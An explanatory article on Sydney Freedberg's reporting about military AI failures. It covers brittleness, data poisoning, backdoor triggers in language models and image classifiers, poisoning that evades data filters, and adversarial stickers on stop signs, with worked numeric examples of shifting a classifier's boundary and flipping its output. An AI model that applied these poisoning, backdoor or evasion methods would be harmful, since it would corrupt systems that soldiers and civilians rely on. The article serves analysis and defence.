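# Sydney J. Freedberg Jr. on adversarial attacks and the fragility of military AI

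## Who is Sydney Freedberg, and why does he say military AI makes mistakes no human would?

Sydney J. Freedberg Jr. is a journalist who covers military technology for Breaking Defense, a trade publication. According to his biography there, he began reporting on defence at the magazine *National Journal* in 1997, joined Breaking Defense in 2011, served as its deputy editor for its first decade, and is now a contributing editor who concentrates on cyber, robotics and AI. Between 2016 and 2024 he wrote several times about how military AI can fail because of unfamiliar conditions, false data or deception by an enemy. He called some of these failures "artificial stupidity". The software of those years could beat every human at Go but still mistake a toothbrush for a baseball bat.

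### The Third Offset and the War Algorithm

Freedberg was writing about the Third Offset Strategy, a Pentagon effort already under way in the mid-2010s to keep its lead over Russia and China, largely through AI and human-machine teams. An offset makes up for a disadvantage by shifting the competition to an area where one is stronger. In the 1950s President Eisenhower relied on nuclear weapons because matching the Soviet bloc's conventional forces would have cost too much, and from the mid-1970s the United States used better technology to counter larger forces. By 2016 rivals had caught up in precision weapons, one of the trends that NDU Press (2016), the National Defense University's publisher, gave as a reason to rethink how America fights.

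Arati Prabhakar then directed the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds early, risky research for the Pentagon. In *Strategy and Implementation of the Department of Defense's Technology Offsets Initiative*, Prabhakar (2016) told a Senate subcommittee not to expect the decades of superiority that the earlier offsets had aimed for, because technical skill now spreads too quickly. The military would need systems it could keep improving. In Breaking Defense's *Faster Than Thought*, from February 2016, her deputy had described software that would track a battle and give the commander two or three courses of action. Prabhakar had already warned there that such systems can produce "solutions that violate common sense because they lack the context".

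Breaking Defense ran a series on military AI called "The War Algorithm", its name for the code the Pentagon hoped to get, which could find a path to victory in the confusion of battle. The strategy assumed that people and AI together are more powerful than either alone. Freedberg, writing in the series in 2017, called that "an aspiration, not a certainty". He also pointed out that banning robots that fire by themselves would not remove the danger, because people also die if intelligence software mistakes a hospital for a terrorist hide-out or a robotic truck brings the wrong ammunition.

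### How a classifier learns

Much of what follows concerns classifiers, programs that assign an input to a category, such as "tank" or "decoy". A classifier learns what a tank looks like from training data, thousands of images that people have labelled with the right answer, rather than from written rules. The program is a very long formula with millions of adjustable numbers that turns an image into a score for each category. A training procedure measures the error between the scores and the human label, then adjusts every number slightly to reduce it. In symbols, given images x₁ to xₙ, labels y₁ to yₙ and adjustable numbers θ, the procedure searches for the θ that minimises the average error, (1/n) Σ L(f_θ(xᵢ), yᵢ), where f_θ is the program and L measures the error on one image. Developers then test the result on images they held back from training.

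That formula favours whatever separates the categories in the training data, whether or not it has anything to do with tanks. If every tank picture happens to show snow, the program can identify tanks by the snow. The scores also usually pass through a last step that makes them add up to 100%, so even a photograph of a teapot is scored as some mixture of tank and decoy. Engineers call the top score the program's confidence, but it measures only how far one listed category beats the others. An ordinary classifier has no output for whether the image looks anything like the training data.

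Four kinds of trouble come up repeatedly in Freedberg's reporting and in the research:

- Brittleness is a sharp loss of performance when conditions differ from those the developers trained or programmed for. It needs no enemy: *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) has the example of a car designed for American roads and then imported to Britain.
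- An adversarial example is an input that someone alters on purpose so that a trained system misreads it, such as a stop sign with a few stickers on it.
- Data poisoning strikes earlier. An attacker corrupts the training data, so that the system learns something false or gains a hidden fault.
- Spoofing means feeding a sensor a false signal or appearance. It is much older than AI, and an inflatable tank may fool a human analyst as well.

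### The baby with the toothbrush

On 2 May 2016 Prabhakar spoke at the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank. Breaking Defense covered the talk under the headline *Jammers, Not Terminators*. She began with a system that had correctly identified a construction worker in an orange vest at the roadside. Then she showed a picture of a baby holding a toothbrush, which software had captioned "a young boy is holding a baseball bat". She said that "when they're wrong they're wrong in ways that no human would ever be".

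Defense One's *Pentagon research chief* reported the same remark, with the qualification that machines were already statistically better than people at identifying images. Her claim was therefore more about the kind of error than the number. A machine can make fewer mistakes than a person and still be harder to supervise, because supervisors can't predict its mistakes by imagining the ones they would make themselves.

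The caption came from research software by Andrej Karpathy and Li Fei-Fei of Stanford University, and it reflects the image software of the mid-2010s. General-purpose models in 2026 describe ordinary snapshots like this one without trouble, so the caption is not evidence about them. The Stanford program was also not a military system; it wrote sentences about photographs. Wood, Robbins and colleagues (2026) argue in *Stop Saying "AI"* that a criticism of one type of military AI does not always apply to another type, and the same caution applies to drawing conclusions about weapons from a photo caption.

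The Breaking Defense reporter took the step anyway, with some care. He suggested that a future armed robot might mistake a civilian holding a broom for a fighter holding a rifle, and open fire. He added in a parenthesis that experienced soldiers have made this kind of mistake. That is fair, but it weakens his example of an error no human would make.

The headline referred to the contrast between seeing and sensing radio waves. By the reporter's count, humans have a head start of about 530 million years in visual perception, but they have no natural ability to perceive radio signals, so AI has to catch up with people in vision but not in the radio spectrum. This is why DARPA was enthusiastic about "cognitive electronic warfare", in which an aircraft picks out an unfamiliar radar signal and works out how to jam it on the spot. In 2016, that job could take human analysts weeks to years. Prabhakar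 told the Senate that DARPA was already working to move the technology into the F-18 and F-35.

The contrast shows where a machine is most useful, but it doesn't show that the machine is reliable there. A jammer is designed to handle new signals, so it has to perform well outside its training data, and an operator can't look at a radio wave and see that the machine's answer is silly. A year later, Freedberg's own list of lethal failures included an electronic warfare pod that fails to jam an incoming missile.

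### Two kinds of stupidity

Freedberg got the idea from Prabhakar. The label "artificial stupidity" followed in June 2017, when he published *Artificial Stupidity: When Artificial Intelligence + Human = Disaster* in Breaking Defense. He was reporting from a conference at Johns Hopkins University's Applied Physics Laboratory, and he reprinted the toothbrush picture.

Freedberg argued that a program that wins at Go can be dangerous in battle because chess and Go, unlike war, are "literally black-and-white". The rules define what each piece can do, each piece occupies one definite place, and every move leads towards victory or defeat. Suchi Saria, a Johns Hopkins researcher who works on AI in medicine, explained that a machine can therefore go through hundreds of past games and tally which moves tend to end in wins. In medicine, she said, cause and effect are often unclear. Freedberg likened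 the doctor who reads between the lines of a patient's symptoms to the commander who has what Clausewitz called *coup d'oeil*, the ability to sense from a mass of contradictory reports where an enemy is vulnerable. He wrote that AI could not do either "yet".

Another reason, which Freedberg leaves implicit, is that a Go program can play millions of practice games under the same conditions as the match, while no army can rehearse a war that way. Saria mainly warned that as soon as the test environment departs from the training environment, "your generalization suffers". Her remedy was that systems "need to know when they don't know", meaning they should recognise when an input is new and tell the human supervisor.

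Paul Scharre, a military analyst whom Freedberg interviewed, described a more dramatic failure than the suffering performance Saria spoke of. He said that automation is brittle and that outside the bounds of its programming "it goes from super smart to super dumb in an instant". But he was talking about software that people program for a bounded problem, whereas Saria was talking about software that learns from examples.

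Freedberg's phrase also covers two problems. One is machine error that needs no human involvement, as with the toothbrush. The other is the failure of a human and a machine together, which is what the "+ Human" in his headline refers to. He opened with a Tesla crash, the loss of Air France 447 and Patriot missiles that shot down friendly aircraft, and blamed all three on people's over-reliance on limited automation. Too often, he wrote, humans and AI are "stupider than the sum of their parts". This second sense spread first. Within days, Crowder (2017) passed it on to readers of the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* in *As if people weren't dumb enough*.

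The two problems need different fixes, because better training data may correct a misreading but won't help when an operator has stopped paying attention. Scharre complained that engineers often respond to human error by "trying to design the human away", when a working team has to include the person from the start. A later report from the Center for Strategic and International Studies in Washington, *Artificial Intelligence and War* (2025), separates the causes more clearly than Freedberg's label does, tracing AI errors to the training data, the algorithm, or the user's interpretation of the result.

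### A targeting program that was confidently wrong

In 2017 the claim about brittleness was based on general research and analogy. *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate*, a Defense One article from December 2021, gave a military example. In it, Major General Daniel Simpson, a senior Air Force intelligence official, described a test of an experimental target-recognition program. The Air Force first gave the program data from a sensor looking for a single surface-to-surface missile at an oblique angle, then switched to another sensor looking for several missiles from almost directly overhead. Simpson said the program was right "maybe about 25 percent of the time", though its confidence was 90%. He called it "confidently wrong" and blamed the people who had chosen the training data.

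This fits Saria's warning closely, and the 65-point gap between confidence and accuracy is the opposite of what she recommends. But the evidence is thin. It is one official's spoken summary of an experiment, with no count of images or categories. The sensor, the angle and the number of missiles all changed at once, so nobody can tell how much each change reduced accuracy. The program is also at least five years old. Simpson himself did not think the Air Force should stop pursuing AI for finding targets.

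In *How Much of SAR Vehicle Recognition Is the Vehicle?*, Shaya (2026) tested how much modern networks rely on the background when they identify vehicles in synthetic aperture radar, which makes images of the ground from radar echoes. On MSTAR, a public set of radar images of ten military vehicles, the network scored 99%. Shaya then blanked out the middle of every image, including the vehicle, and trained and tested the network again. It still scored 73%, where guessing would give 10%, using only a thin frame of background that gave it clues like the snow in the earlier example.

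A newer, larger dataset, with 40 civilian vehicle types in several landscapes, shows how much this reduces accuracy. A network trained on images from two simple landscapes scored 97% there and 23% in landscapes it had not seen. Hiding the background raised the second figure to 31%, so the background had been misleading the network. A model pretrained on about 180,000 radar images did no better, at 17%.

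Shaya also varied the angle from which the radar looks down, holding the amount of training data fixed. Networks trained at a single angle scored 83 to 89% at that angle. Accuracy averaged 57% when the nearest training angle was 15 degrees away, 39% at 30 degrees and 26% at 45. The last figure is close to Simpson's, but this is partly coincidence, since accuracy depends on how many categories a program must choose among. The experiment does show that a change of angle alone, with the same sensor and one vehicle per image, is enough to ruin performance. It also suggests that Saria and Scharre were each partly right, because accuracy fell gradually as the angle changed but collapsed when the landscape changed.

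One more of Shaya's experiments comes closest to military practice, where an army will have plenty of images of some vehicles and few of its enemy's newest. Thirty vehicle types had training images at the test angle and ten did not. At a 45-degree gap, accuracy on the missing ten fell to 9%, against 22% when no type had images at that angle, and the network assigned nine in ten of their images to one of the thirty familiar types. An analyst would see a system that performs well on most vehicles and puts a definite, wrong name to the rest. (Shaya calls these identifications confident, but the experiment counted the names and did not measure the confidence scores.)

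These are laboratory results on public data, and the angle tests used small training sets, so a classified system trained on far more images may do better. Using a larger model does not seem to be a reliable fix on its own. *SULAND v2* (2026), a benchmark for spotting landmines in camera images from drones and ground robots, found that larger models did not consistently keep more of their accuracy in unfamiliar surroundings, and that the ranking of the detectors changed when the surroundings changed.

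Saria's remedy has become a research field called out-of-distribution detection. According to the review *Out-of-distribution detection in 3D applications* (2025), a model needs a dedicated mechanism to identify inputs that differ greatly from its training data. *Distribution Shift Detection in Remote Sensing Imagery using Machine Learning Models* (2026) compares how quickly and how accurately three monitoring tools detect a shift in the data. Shaya proposes a simpler check for radar. The operator always knows the angle of the image, so the software can measure how far it is from the angle of the nearest training image of each candidate vehicle, and pass the decision to an analyst when the gap is large. This rule would probably have flagged Simpson's overhead images, but it would not have flagged a new landscape seen from a familiar angle.

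## How can bad or falsified training data undermine a military AI?

The Air Force's targeting program failed because its training data, though genuine, covered too few situations. In *Big Bad Data*, published in Breaking Defense in November 2018, Freedberg described a wider set of data problems, including some caused by an enemy. He was reporting from a conference where officials from the National Security Agency (NSA) and the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA) had spoken. He wrote that machine learning needs large datasets, and that a dataset "may be too small, mislabeled, inaccurate, or outright falsified by malicious actors". The article doesn't distinguish between three problems that need different remedies.

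### Scarce, exposed and falsified data

Labeled training data can be scarce even without enemy interference. Todd Myers, who led automation at the NGA, told Freedberg that "even Google doesn't have enough labeled training data". An agency with satellites has plenty of pictures, but someone has to decide whether each one shows a tank or a decoy. If that person guesses wrong, the program learns the mistake. Brookings' *Why the AI revolution hasn’t swept the military* also links the military's slow adoption of AI to the data available to it.

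Because good data is hard to get, organisations share it widely, and an enemy may hold a copy. "If I know your data, I can create ways to fake out your system," said Brian Sadler, a senior scientist at the Army Research Laboratory. Without altering the data, the enemy can train its own version of the program and search for mistakes, or look for what the data is missing. An enemy who had seen the training images in Shaya's radar experiments would know which ten vehicle types had no pictures at the test angle, and could send those vehicles.

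The flaws an enemy finds this way may be accidental. Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues (2026), in *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report*, describe a programme run by IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence community, to find hidden faults in trained models. They call a shortcut that a model learns on its own, such as associating cows with grass, a "natural Trojan", because an attacker can sometimes exploit it like a planted fault.

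Freedberg wrote that, at worst, the enemy feeds you false data, so the AI learns the enemy's version of reality. This is called data poisoning, and it doesn't always require breaking into a system. Reese and colleagues describe how large public datasets are spread over many web domains, some of which expire. An attacker can buy an expired domain and replace the files, and developers who still trust the address will download the replacements.

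### How three false readings hide a tank

Suppose a simple classifier tells tanks from decoys by heat alone. Its training data has three tanks, with readings of 8, 9 and 10, and three decoys, with readings of 2, 3 and 4. The averages are 9 and 3, so the program sets its boundary at the midpoint, 6, and labels anything hotter a tank.

Now an enemy slips in three false readings of 9 labelled "decoy". The decoy average rises to 6 and the boundary moves to 7.5, so a tank that reads 7, perhaps because its engine has been off for a while, passes as a decoy. The program still classifies all six genuine readings correctly, so testing it on them would not reveal the problem.

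This poison is easy to spot. Anyone who looked through the data would find three decoys as hot as a tank, and the program would classify them as tanks despite their labels, because 9 is above the new boundary. A more careful attacker could add four false readings of 7 instead. The decoy average would become about 5.3 and the boundary about 7.1, so the program would still mistake the tank at 7 for a decoy, but every reading in the training data would be on the side of the boundary that matches its label.

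Adding more accurate data helps in this example. With thirty genuine decoys averaging 3, the three false 9s move the boundary only to about 6.3, so the program recognises the tank again. The same remedy does not necessarily work for large neural networks.

### Experts and the thumbs-up button

Someone has to check the AI's homework, as Freedberg put it, and that generally means people. Deborah Frincke, then the NSA's research director, wanted programmers to work with veteran specialists in fields such as camouflage or enemy radio signals. Such an expert would probably ask why a decoy was as hot as a running engine. Expert labelling therefore helps when labels are scarce or falsification is clumsy. It does little about exposure, because a well-labelled dataset is just as useful to an enemy who has a copy.

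Frincke's other remedy was continuous correction. The NSA let its analysts give each output a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, and the software team used the votes to improve the model. "Over time, it becomes very strong," she said.

Freedberg's article also contains a reason for doubt, though he doesn't present it as one. He mentions Tay, a 2016 Microsoft chatbot that trolls taught to produce racist abuse within hours. Hershkovitz (2026), in *Data Poisoning Primer*, uses Tay to show how quickly users can redirect a model just by interacting with it. Anyone could talk to Tay, whereas the NSA's users are its own analysts, so a mob attack is unlikely. But a disloyal analyst could still mislead the model, and a tired one could agree with it out of habit and feed its errors back as truth.

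An enemy could even corrupt the feedback without compromising an analyst. Suppose it heats three decoys to a reading of 9. The program classifies them as tanks, but the analysts recognize the trick and vote thumbs-down, so the readings enter the training data as decoys. These are the same three readings as in the poisoning example, and the boundary still moves to 7.5 even though the labels are now true.

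Reese and colleagues report that spammers have tried something similar on Gmail, gradually shifting what the filter classified as spam. They also describe a laboratory attack on the human ratings that developers use to train chatbots, in which mislabelling around 5% of the data planted a secret command that unlocked harmful answers. The software team could catch some of this by reviewing votes before each round of retraining, but corrections would arrive more slowly.

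### The Army's worry in 2024

Freedberg returned to the subject in an April 2024 Breaking Defense article, *‘Poisoned’ data could wreck AIs in wartime, warns Army software acquisition chief*. "I don't think our data is poisoned now," said the chief, Jennifer Swanson, a deputy assistant secretary of the Army, but she said the Army had to know how a near-peer adversary might attack it. She also said that any commercial chatbot that learns from the internet "is poisoned today". She was using the word loosely, because most of the misinformation chatbots absorb was not posted to sabotage them.

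Swanson worried less about chatbots than about what she called "regular" AI, the algorithms that soldiers would use to make decisions in battle. She thought the military could fix its chatbots by training them on verified data inside a secure, firewalled network, and she expected one that summer for sensitive but unclassified work. *The Calculus of Caution* (2024), her article for the Army's acquisition magazine, illustrates the greater danger with a semi-autonomous drone. If the enemy jams its communications, the drone must rely on its internal data to navigate, identify targets and decide when to engage. She proposed three layers of protection, with the most expensive defences reserved for systems the Army cannot let anyone compromise.

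A firewall stops outsiders from altering data, but it can't check whether the data was true when it came in. Much of what an army knows about enemy vehicles comes from watching them, so the enemy can influence the data before it reaches the firewall.

The Army also wanted to buy algorithms from industry, which trains them elsewhere. It had planned to make contractors submit an "AI bill of materials", including an outline of the data behind each algorithm. According to Breaking Defense's *‘AI-BOM’ bombs*, it dropped the idea after companies objected, and settled for a summary that one official compared to a baseball card. The Army would instead test and retrain the algorithms in its own environment, under Project Linchpin. In April Swanson had admitted to her conference audience that the Army did not yet fully know how to run such a secure pipeline for building and updating AI. She said it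 had asked about a hundred companies how they did it, and they had no ready answer.

### Is AI really unpredictable software that keeps learning?

Swanson asked, "How do you actually test AI, because it is not deterministic?" Freedberg explained that traditional code always gives the same output for the same input, while ChatGPT answers the same question differently each time. Fox News quoted Swanson's colleague Young Bang making a similar point: "You can't test it the way that we test deterministic models."

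This is only partly right. A trained network is a formula with fixed numbers. A chatbot uses the formula to score every possible next word, or piece of a word, and then a separate step draws one at random, favouring the high scores. Most of the variation comes from that draw. If the operator sets the software to always take the top score, the answers mostly repeat, although tiny rounding differences between runs can still change which word scores highest when the scores are close. A classifier that sorts tanks from decoys normally has no random draw, so it gives the same answer for the same image every time.

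Swanson's difficulty is real, but it arises instead because testers can't try every possible image, and nothing guarantees that a slightly different image will get the same answer. Poisoning makes this worse because an attacker can plant a backdoor, a hidden fault that appears only in the presence of a trigger, such as a particular mark painted on a vehicle. The program may then pass every test that doesn't include the trigger.

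Freedberg also wrote that machine-learning algorithms "keep learning as they're exposed to new data", and Swanson asked how to stop such a system from going "completely wild" on the battlefield. Some systems learn while in use, as Tay did. Many others stay fixed after training until the developers retrain them and release a new version. Poisoned data can affect a version of these systems only if it arrives before a known date, and testers can examine each version before soldiers get it.

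AI agents, programs that plan and carry out tasks with other software, may keep notes in a memory that they consult later. Reese and colleagues describe an attack that plants false records in this memory merely by interacting with the agent. The attack changes the agent's behaviour without changing the underlying model.

### How much poison is enough?

Most of the recent experiments use language models. In the largest one on early training, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, trained 72 models from scratch, each with between 600 million and 13 billion adjustable numbers. The work was a collaboration between the AI company Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute. The researchers mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training text. Each poisoned document contained ordinary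 text, a trigger phrase and gibberish.

With 250 poisoned documents in their training data, models of every size wrote normally until the trigger appeared, then produced gibberish. A hundred documents were not enough. The 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the largest model's training text, which contained more than twenty times as much clean text as the smallest model's. The researchers found the same pattern in fine-tuning, a later and smaller round of training that adapts a finished model. Raising the clean data from 1,000 examples to 100,000 made little difference.

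So dilution, which rescued the heat classifier, did not rescue these models. The likely reason is that every heat reading pulls on the same average, while a large network can store a rule about the trigger separately. Clean documents that never contain the trigger give the training procedure little reason to change that rule. (Further clean training did slowly weaken a backdoor in some of the experiments.)

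Gibberish is easy to teach, however. In its account of the study, Anthropic cautions that the result may not hold for larger models or more harmful behaviour, and Souly and colleagues did not show that their backdoors survive the later training that turns a raw model into an assistant. Anthropic adds that an attacker's main obstacle is getting anything into the training data at all, because someone who could guarantee the inclusion of one poisoned web page could make that page longer. This supports Swanson's firewall, which is meant to keep poisoned data out.

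The success of other attacks depends on the share of training data that is poisoned, rather than the number of poisoned examples. In *Phantom Transfer*, Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) found that 2,000 poisoned examples among 5,000 worked as well as 4,000 among 10,000. Their basic attack had no trigger and shifted a model's general attitude, which is closer to moving the tank boundary than to planting a password. An army therefore can't set one safe limit on poisoned data, whether as a number or as a percentage.

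### Does checking the data catch it?

Draganov and colleagues designed their attack to survive curation. They told one language model to be fond of a target, such as the United Kingdom, and to give very short answers to everyday requests. Then they deleted every answer with a detectable reference to the target. The remaining answers were sentences like "The machine was designed by the engineer." Models trained on these answers still began to name the target as their favourite.

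The researchers then tried to clean the data. No filter based on word counts or on a language model's judgement flagged more than 6% of the poisoned examples, about the rate at which such filters flag clean ones. After filtering with the best-informed filter, which had a full description of the attack, GPT-4.1 still named the United Kingdom in 56% of its answers, compared with 50% when the researchers simply removed a random tenth of the data. The attack also still worked after another model rewrote every answer.

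This is bad news for automated curation, though the test was severe because all the training examples in the main experiments were poisoned. Inducing a fondness for Britain is also very different from inducing a targeting error. The researchers did not test human reviewers, so Frincke's experts might do better, but it is hard to imagine what an expert would object to in a sentence about an engineer.

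Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) found in *Homeopathic Learning* that adding correctly labelled training data can also make a planted trigger more effective. One of their experiments used an image classifier, which is closer to Freedberg's subject. They took 500 images of handwritten digits from 0 to 4, added a white patch to one corner, and labelled them all "7". The training data also held correctly labelled images of 5, 6, 8 and 9. After training, the patch made the classifier misread those other digits as 7 only 9.8% of the time. When the researchers added 9,000 clean, correctly labelled images of 0 to 4, the figure rose to 60.5%. Adding the same number of images of 5, 6, 8 and 9 instead lowered it to 6.2%.

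Their explanation is that the poisoned data is ambiguous. The patch always appears on a digit from 0 to 4, so the label "7" might belong to the patch or to the digits. Clean images of the same digits settle the question, and the classifier learns that the patch means 7. Clarke and colleagues put this into a simple formula:

L = 1 / (1 + c/nₚ + c/(a + q·n꜀))

L is the share of the planted behaviour that appears when the trigger is present, nₚ and n꜀ are the numbers of poisoned and clean examples, and q measures, from 0 to 1, how closely the clean examples resemble the poisoned ones. The constants a and c represent how hard it is to train the model to link the behaviour to the task and to the trigger, and c is much larger. With a at 50 and c at 1,500, the formula gives an L of about 3% for 5,000 poisoned examples alone and 76% when 100,000 closely matched clean examples are added. In an experiment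 with the same numbers of examples, adding the clean ones raised the rate at which a language model followed a planted habit of answering in German whenever a certain name came up from 0% to 72%. The researchers chose the constants to illustrate the effect, so the close match does not confirm the formula.

With or without the clean data, the 500 poisoned digits almost always caused the model to read a patched 0, 1, 2, 3 or 4 as a 7, and a tester who tried the patch on those digits would have noticed. Adding the clean data spread the fault to digits the attacker had never altered. Approving each batch separately is therefore not enough for an army that buys data from several suppliers, because a batch that looks weak on its own may become dangerous when mixed with others.

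The remaining option is to check the finished model, and the IARPA teams developed two main ways to do this. One looks for statistical oddities in the model's numbers, which is fast and works best on small models. The other works backwards to find an input that sets off the fault, which is more powerful but takes much more computing. Reese and colleagues judge that traditional detection methods fail on today's large language models because the range of possible inputs is enormous, and that nobody can yet remove a backdoor and be certain it is gone. A small target classifier should be easier to check, so testers may have the most success with the "regular" AI that worried Swanson most.

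By August 2026 the Army had cybersecurity teams continuously scanning new battlefield software during integration and use, according to Axios' *How the Army is securing its AI battlefield future* (2026). Conventional scans look for flaws in code, so finding a backdoor in a model's learned weights takes separate tests.

### Attacks outside the laboratory

The experiments show what an attacker with access to the data could do, but they don't show that anyone has done it to a military system. Reese and colleagues write that most publicly disclosed cases are academic demonstrations or fairly simple attempts, and that hidden triggers "are not currently being seen in the wild". When researchers ran the programme's detectors on models in public repositories, they found no coordinated attacks on widely used systems, but they did find reports of criminals distributing models that carried ordinary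 malicious code.

Hershkovitz is more alarmed and calls data poisoning "no longer a hypothetical vulnerability". None of his four main cases involves a military system, however. They are Tay, the manipulation of Wikipedia and a large image dataset, a Russian-linked network that plants propaganda where AI systems may pick it up, and a research study on dosing a blood thinner. These cases support his claim better for civilian AI than for weapons. Still, the lack of military cases isn't very reassuring, because a good backdoor stays dormant until someone needs it, and an army that found one would have reasons to keep quiet.

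In the Lieber Institute's *Data Poisoning as a Covert Weapon* (2025), the Army lawyer Aaron Conti argued that the United States should secretly poison its adversaries' military AI. In one of his hypothetical examples, the poisoning makes enemy drones misidentify American vehicles. He thought the surest method, though also the hardest and riskiest, was to recruit an engineer who already works on the enemy's system. A firewall around verified data would do little to stop that person.

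## How can an enemy fool a working military AI, and how practical is it?

An enemy who can't corrupt the training data can still try to deceive the finished system. Armies deceived sensors long before AI. In his 2018 article for Breaking Defense, Freedberg recalled the inflatable tanks of the Second World War, which he said looked real enough in photographs to make Hitler think the D-Day landings were a feint. In 1999 Serbian troops added pans of warm water to their decoys so NATO's infrared sensors would detect heat where its cameras showed a vehicle.

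Freedberg also mentioned the defence of pointing several kinds of sensor at the same target, because a trick that fools one may not fool the others. A rubber tank, for example, reflects radar very differently from a steel one. Each extra sensor makes a decoy more expensive but not impossible to build. In Freedberg's Serbian example, the Serbs built one to fool two kinds of sensor at once.

The software also has to combine the sensors sensibly. In *Operational Feasibility of Adversarial Attacks Against Artificial Intelligence*, a RAND Corporation study from about 2022, Zhang, Hartnett and colleagues examined the Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018. The car had a camera, radar and lidar, which measures distance with laser pulses. In the last 5.6 seconds before the crash, its software reclassified the pedestrian at least six times. Each time, it discarded the record of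 her movements, so it had too little history to predict that she would cross the car's path. The researchers concluded that a simple majority vote among sensors may not be enough, and that software should keep tracking an object even when its label changes.

### An opportunity for the attacker

In February 2019 Breaking Defense's *Attacking Artificial Intelligence* presented the weaknesses of AI as good news for the United States, because Russia and China were building military AI too. It reported on a special operations conference where Mike Kramer spoke. Kramer led the technology and strategy branch of a Pentagon organisation for defeating improvised threats. He called enemy autonomy "an attack surface", a set of points where the other side can interfere, and said, "We are attacking the autonomy, not just the platform."

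The reporter's example was the Uran-9, a small Russian robotic tank. He suggested that soldiers could use hacking, jamming and deception to confuse its algorithms rather than wait to shoot at it. This groups attacks on AI with attacks on other parts of the robot, since cutting its radio link may stop it whether or not it has any AI.

Shane Shaneman of Carnegie Mellon University described the "AI stack", a diagram his colleague Andrew Moore devised to explain how to build an AI system. Planning software needs a model of the world, which machine learning builds using data and computing power. Shaneman said an attacker could use the same diagram to work out how to take a system apart. The reporter compared the stack to a tower of Jenga blocks that collapses if anyone disturbs a single layer, but this overstates the fragility, because an attack on the computers that trained a model does not affect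 a copy already running on a drone.

Shaneman also said that a modern jet engine for an F-16 has some 5,000 sensors, each a potential "injection point" for false data or malicious code. An enemy would still have to reach the sensor or its data link. Many of an engine's sensors also measure related things, so a false reading from one may contradict the others and help the defender notice the attack.

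Nick Wager of the Defense Threat Reduction Agency agreed that autonomy looks like an Achilles' heel, but said this was true for both sides. He expected rivals to accept more risk than the United States and gain an early advantage, then struggle because they don't let junior leaders make decisions. "We are good at this," he said, "and we can be better than the threat." The article gives little evidence for this beyond a view of American culture as creative and improvising. The mathematics behind these attacks works the same way for everyone, and Zhang and colleagues note that researchers publish most new attacks openly.

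### How a thousand tiny changes flip an answer

Suppose a classifier takes in a picture as 1,000 brightness values. It multiplies each value by a weight of either +0.01 or −0.01, adds the results, and labels the picture a tank if the total is above zero. One picture of a tank has a total of +0.6.

An attacker who knows the weights darkens every point with a positive weight by 0.1 and brightens every point with a negative weight by the same amount. Each change lowers the score by only 0.001, but all 1,000 together lower it by 1.0, to −0.4, and the program outputs "decoy". In symbols, the score is s = Σ wᵢxᵢ + b, where the x are the inputs, the w are the weights and b is a constant. Moving every input by ε against its weight changes s by −ε Σ|wᵢ|, which here is −0.1 × 10. Any ε above 0.06 would have been enough to change the output.

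Random changes of the same size would mostly cancel out, typically shifting the score by about 0.03 (0.001 × √1,000), a twentieth of what the attacker needs. A classifier can therefore handle a grainy picture well and still fail on one that someone has altered slightly but deliberately.

A neural network doesn't have one fixed weight per pixel, but an attacker with a copy of the network can calculate how the score would change if each pixel became a little brighter, and use those slopes in place of weights. The attack adjusts the picture while the program stays fixed, whereas training adjusts the numbers in the program.

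But an enemy in the field usually can't adjust every pixel in someone else's camera. A sticker covers only part of the picture. If it covers 100 of the 1,000 inputs in this example, it has to change each by more than 0.6 to flip the answer, and people can see a change that large. Physical attacks therefore tend to use bold patterns.

### Does the attacker need to know the model?

According to the 2019 article, an adversary who sees enough of an AI's inputs and outputs can deduce what its algorithms are doing in between. For the simple classifier above this is literally true. If it reveals its score, an attacker can submit one picture, then change one input at a time, and know every weight after 1,001 tries. On a battlefield the enemy would be lucky to see more than whether a drone attacked. (The reporter also described "manifolds" as formulae that machine learning uses to extract patterns.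 A manifold is a kind of space, such as a curved surface, and not a formula.)

An attacker may not need an exact copy of the program. Zhang and colleagues trained a small program to sort tiny pictures of everyday objects, which it did correctly 73% of the time. An attack based on full knowledge of the program reduced this to 8%. An attacker who knew neither its design nor its training data could still reduce it to 18% by training a stand-in, altering pictures to fool the stand-in, and using those pictures on the real program. When the attacker also had the training data, the exposure Sadler had warned Freedberg about, accuracy fell to 16%. Secrecy gave little protection in this experiment, but the attacker had the large advantage of being able to alter every pixel digitally.

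To counter an enemy who studies your AI, Shaneman proposed "algorithmic agility", or constantly adjusting the model's weights so that the enemy has no fixed target. His slides, published by the conference's host, the trade association NDIA, illustrate the idea with AlphaGo, a Go-playing program whose successive versions improved quickly between 2015 and 2017. That improvement isn't evidence that changing a program protects it.

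The RAND researchers tested a version of the idea in which an army divides its training data among several models and swaps in a spare when an enemy steals the one in use. Three models, each trained on a third of the data, scored only 10 to 12% under the attack that left the model trained on all the data at 18%. The researchers concluded that this approach generally does more harm than good unless data is unlimited.

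Retraining the model worked much better. In a radar simulation, the same researchers placed metal reflectors on military vehicles, which cut the software's score for finding and identifying them from 57 to 32. Retraining it on images of vehicles with reflectors brought the score back to 56. But it is hard to know when to retrain, because a defender won't notice a vehicle that has been successfully hidden.

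### What happened to the stop sign

The 2019 article's "most famous example" was an experiment in which reflective tape caused the AIs used in self-driving cars to mistake a stop sign for a speed limit sign. The researchers had not tested any self-driving cars, although a picture caption claimed that they had "tricked self-driving cars".

Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2017), in *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification*, attacked two sign classifiers they had built themselves. The main one recognised 17 common American signs and was right 91% of the time on its test images. They calculated where on a stop sign the classifier was most vulnerable, then designed a pattern to put there that would still work from different distances and angles. They printed it on paper and stuck it to a real sign as black and white rectangles, which they hoped people would take for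 graffiti.

In the laboratory, the researchers photographed the sign from 15 positions, up to 40 feet away and at angles of up to 60 degrees. The classifier read it as "Speed Limit 45" every time. Another sticker design, made to look like graffiti lettering, worked in only two thirds of the positions. For the road test, they filmed the sign with a phone mounted on a car driving towards it at up to 20 miles an hour. The classifier misread the sign in 84.8% of the sampled frames, but it read a clean sign correctly in every frame sampled. A similar pattern fooled their other classifier in 80% of the laboratory positions and 87.5% of the sampled road frames.

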